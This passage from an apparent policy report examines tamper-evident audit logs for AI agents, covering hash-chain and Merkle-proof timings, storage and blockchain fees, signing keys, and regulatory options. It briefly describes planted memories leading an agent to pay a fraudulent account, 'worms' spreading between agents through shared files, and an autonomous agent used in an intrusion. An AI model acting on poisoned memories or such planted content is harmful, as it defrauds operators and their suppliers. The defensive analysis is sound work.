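*AuditWeave* (2026) reports that adding an entry to its chain takes 93 times as long as adding a plain entry to a list, but the added time is small because a plain entry takes only a quarter of a microsecond. The slowest two systems in the table make the agent wait until a record is safely stored. Regulators should prefer that behaviour for payments, and the delay is acceptable given that Ouyang and Hou put a typical call to a language model at 100 to 1,000 milliseconds.

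MemLineage's own timings come from a single processor core with nothing else running, and they leave out the language-model judge that can set lineage weights. If the judge's extra model call also takes 100 to 1,000 milliseconds, it takes roughly 500 to 5,000 times as long as the write itself.

The other qualification is that the time MemLineage takes to produce an inclusion proof seems to grow roughly linearly with the size of the log. It took 16.4 microseconds for a log of 16 entries and 298.7 microseconds for a log of 256, so the time rose 18-fold while the log grew 16-fold. Ouyang and Hou attribute the increase to the extra levels in the Merkle tree and say that the time grows with the logarithm of the log's size. But the tree has four levels at 16 entries and eight at 256, so logarithmic growth would have roughly doubled the time.

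If that continued, one proof from a log of a million entries would take about 1.2 seconds, and proofs for eight retrieved memories would take more than nine seconds.

PunkGo has the same problem. Zhang explains that the proof is short, but the program loads every stored hash before building it. Proof time rose from 0.03 milliseconds at ten entries to 19.3 milliseconds at 10,000, and a test with 100,000 entries proved impractical. Loading only the hashes that a proof needs would fix this, so the slowdown is a flaw in new software rather than a limitation of Merkle trees. Still, a regulator should ask for tests on large logs before relying on sub-millisecond claims.

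Checking a whole log can be fast. *Janus* (2026) reports re-verifying 100 million events on a laptop in a little over four minutes.

### Many agents on one chain

Agents that share a hash chain have to take turns writing to it, because each entry's hash is computed using the previous one. Shaw measured what happens when several writers share a chain.

| Arrangement | Records per second | Median wait for each record |
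|---|---|---|
| 1 writer, 1 chain | 56 | 15.6 ms |
| 16 writers, 1 chain | 77 | 196.3 ms |
| 16 writers, 16 chains | 215 | 71.1 ms |

A limit of 77 records a second would not affect the invoice company, but an operator with 1,000 agents, each writing once every ten seconds, would exceed it. Shaw ran all the tests on one laptop, so a server would have a different limit, but records would still have to go through the queue.

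Each record held up the others for about 13 milliseconds. Shaw estimates that saving to disk took only 2.5 milliseconds of that, while the four messages between the program and its database took about 4.5. Moving the database to another building could therefore slow the system more than a faster disk would speed it up. An extra 3 milliseconds per message would add 12 milliseconds to each record and roughly halve the rate.

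Giving each agent its own chain, as Emirdag does, removes most of the waiting, but the chains no longer prove the order of events across agents. If a purchasing agent passes the false account number to the payables agent, investigators would have to rely on timestamps or on links between the two records. Shaw suggests joining several chains at intervals under one Merkle root, which would restore a rough order but require a more complicated checker.

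### Storage and blockchain fees

Storage depends mostly on whether the operator keeps prompts. Suppose a company runs 100 agents, under these assumptions:

- Each agent produces 1,000 log records and 200 model calls a day, every day of the year.
- Each log record takes 512 bytes, as in Agent Flight Recorder.
- Each prompt and reply together take 80,000 bytes, or about 20,000 tokens at four bytes each.
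- The company sends an outsider one checkpoint of 150 bytes every hour.
- It compresses nothing.

| Stored item | Calculation | Size for one year |
|---|---|---|
| Log records | 100 × 1,000 × 365 × 512 bytes | 18.7 GB |
| Prompts and replies | 100 × 200 × 365 × 80,000 bytes | 584 GB |
| Checkpoints | 24 × 365 × 150 bytes | 1.3 MB |

The total is about 603 gigabytes. At an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month, keeping one copy for a year would cost about $145. The assumed record size is realistic, since *Janus* stored its 100 million events in 46 gibibytes, or about 494 bytes each.

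Prompts account for 97% of the total, and much of their text repeats. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends that records refer to content by its hash instead of copying it. The company could then store a document once, even if fifty prompts contained it.

A second writer adds another copy of the records. In one set of tests by Dai and colleagues, the ledger needed to be 1.08 times the size of the records it checked. The stored ledger was 2.78 times their size, because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the ledger kept each version.

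The fee for publishing a checkpoint on a blockchain depends on the network. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared Ethereum's main network with a cheaper "layer 2" network, which bundles transactions before settling them on the main one. For 100,000 events in batches of 100, they estimated fees of $6,885 and $2.30. At the same rates, a fixed schedule would cost the following per year:

| Schedule | Main network | Layer 2 |
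|---|---|---|
| Once a day | $2,513 | $0.84 |
| Once an hour | $60,313 | $20.10 |

They measured the computing work on a test network but assumed prices of 30 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit of work on the main network, 0.01 gwei on layer 2, and $2,500 per ether. The whole 3,000-fold difference comes from the two assumed gwei prices, so real fees could be quite different.

### Keys and the burden on small operators

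The cost of managing the signing keys is harder to estimate. Emirdag requires operators to keep them in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key, or in something equally tamper-resistant. Operators must replace each key at least once a year and record the change in the chain, and the custodian must keep the old public keys so that old records can still be verified.

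A separate device stops thieves from copying the key. It helps little if someone takes over the recording software, because the device will sign whatever that software sends, although Emirdag suggests that it limits the damage in that case too. Simple mistakes can also make signatures unreliable. After errors early in development, Ouyang and Hou changed MemLineage's key registry so that registering a second key under an existing name causes an error. Otherwise, the new key could silently replace the old one, and a machine could falsely attribute old entries to an attacker.

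The European Union gave companies' costs as one reason for postponing the AI Act's logging duties, and a stricter rule would invite the same objection. The objection is stronger coming from small firms, because a shop with one agent can't spread the cost of keys, custody contracts and audits the way a bank with thousands of agents can.

The software need not cost much. Halo-record is free, has about 5,300 lines of code and takes one line to attach to an agent. Dai and colleagues built the core of their second writer from about 230 lines of standard parts, but someone has to update the second writer's format rules when a harness changes. A small firm would probably buy the software from its memory provider. The provider could then hold both the memory and the evidence, so the firm would still need a witness outside the provider.

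The duty should fall on the operator of an agent, such as one that pays invoices. Open-source developers should carry less of the burden, because a volunteer who publishes memory software can't know who will deploy it and has no logs to keep.

### Naming the result and not the technique

Regulators can also write a technique into law too early. The SEC did this when it required write-once storage, and it had to add an alternative 25 years later. Agent records are even less settled, with dozens of rival formats. Emirdag requires one signature algorithm in the draft but promises a later version with methods meant to resist quantum computers.

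The draft handles that change sensibly by letting a chain contain a record that switches to a new algorithm. A checker then uses the old method for earlier entries and the new one for later entries. A law could be less specific still and require only that an independent person with the operator's records and an outside checkpoint be able to detect any later change. Technical standards could then name the algorithms and encodings. Kuan, who controls halo-record's format, welcomes imitators and says the question for any version is whether anyone besides the vendor can verify it.

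Vague rules cause problems too, as the AI Act's omission of tamper-evidence shows. Even if a rule doesn't specify an algorithm, it has to specify the test for compliance.

### Restricting memory

A company could avoid much of this by letting its agents remember less. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that removing recall can be effective against planted memories, but object that it also sacrifices useful memory, as it did in their tests. Spain's data protection authority recommends a middle course, an option to turn memory off for some tasks.

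Partial restrictions look more promising. Ouyang and Hou describe RTW-A, a proposal from a study of "worms" that spread between agents through shared files. After an agent reads a suspect file, RTW-A limits the agent's high-risk abilities but lets it continue other work. The invoice company could go further and let its agent pay only accounts on a register that staff maintain. For a payments agent, that would prevent more fraud than a perfect log, though someone would still need to check who changed the register.

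### Relying on liability and customers

Lawmakers could also let the operator decide what records to keep and make it pay for any harm its agent causes. Emirdag defines the operator as the party responsible for an agent's actions in law and contract. Under strict liability, the supplier would get its money without proving how the agent came to trust the email. The company would then have a good reason to choose whatever safeguards work best, including ones no regulator has thought of.

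Liability works less well when someone has to establish what happened or who was at fault. The operator holds most of the evidence, and an operator that expects to lose may prefer to have poor records. The people harmed may also never learn that an agent's memory was involved, as when a recruitment agent rejects a job applicant because of a false note.

Kuan expects customers and insurers to put some of the pressure on vendors to adopt checkable logs. In Zorz's article, Kuan says that vendors adopt these logs because they help close sales, that a standard called AIUC-1 now requires tamper-evident logging, and that insurers are starting to ask about it. Kuan sells into this market and concedes that most current users of the program are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

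Kuan also cites an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, in which an autonomous agent took roughly 17,600 actions over five days. By Kuan's account, Hugging Face could retrieve only some of the agent's logs and found it impractical to reconstruct the events by hand. A customer could have demanded better records from its own supplier, but it had no contract with the attacker.

A liability law could let operators choose their safeguards but presume, in any dispute over a material action, that an operator without checkable records was at fault. The invoice company could then decide whether a year of checkpoints costs less than losing the dispute with its supplier. This presumption would put little pressure on firms whose victims never sue, so regulators would still need to require records directly from operators whose agents make decisions about jobs, credit or public benefits.
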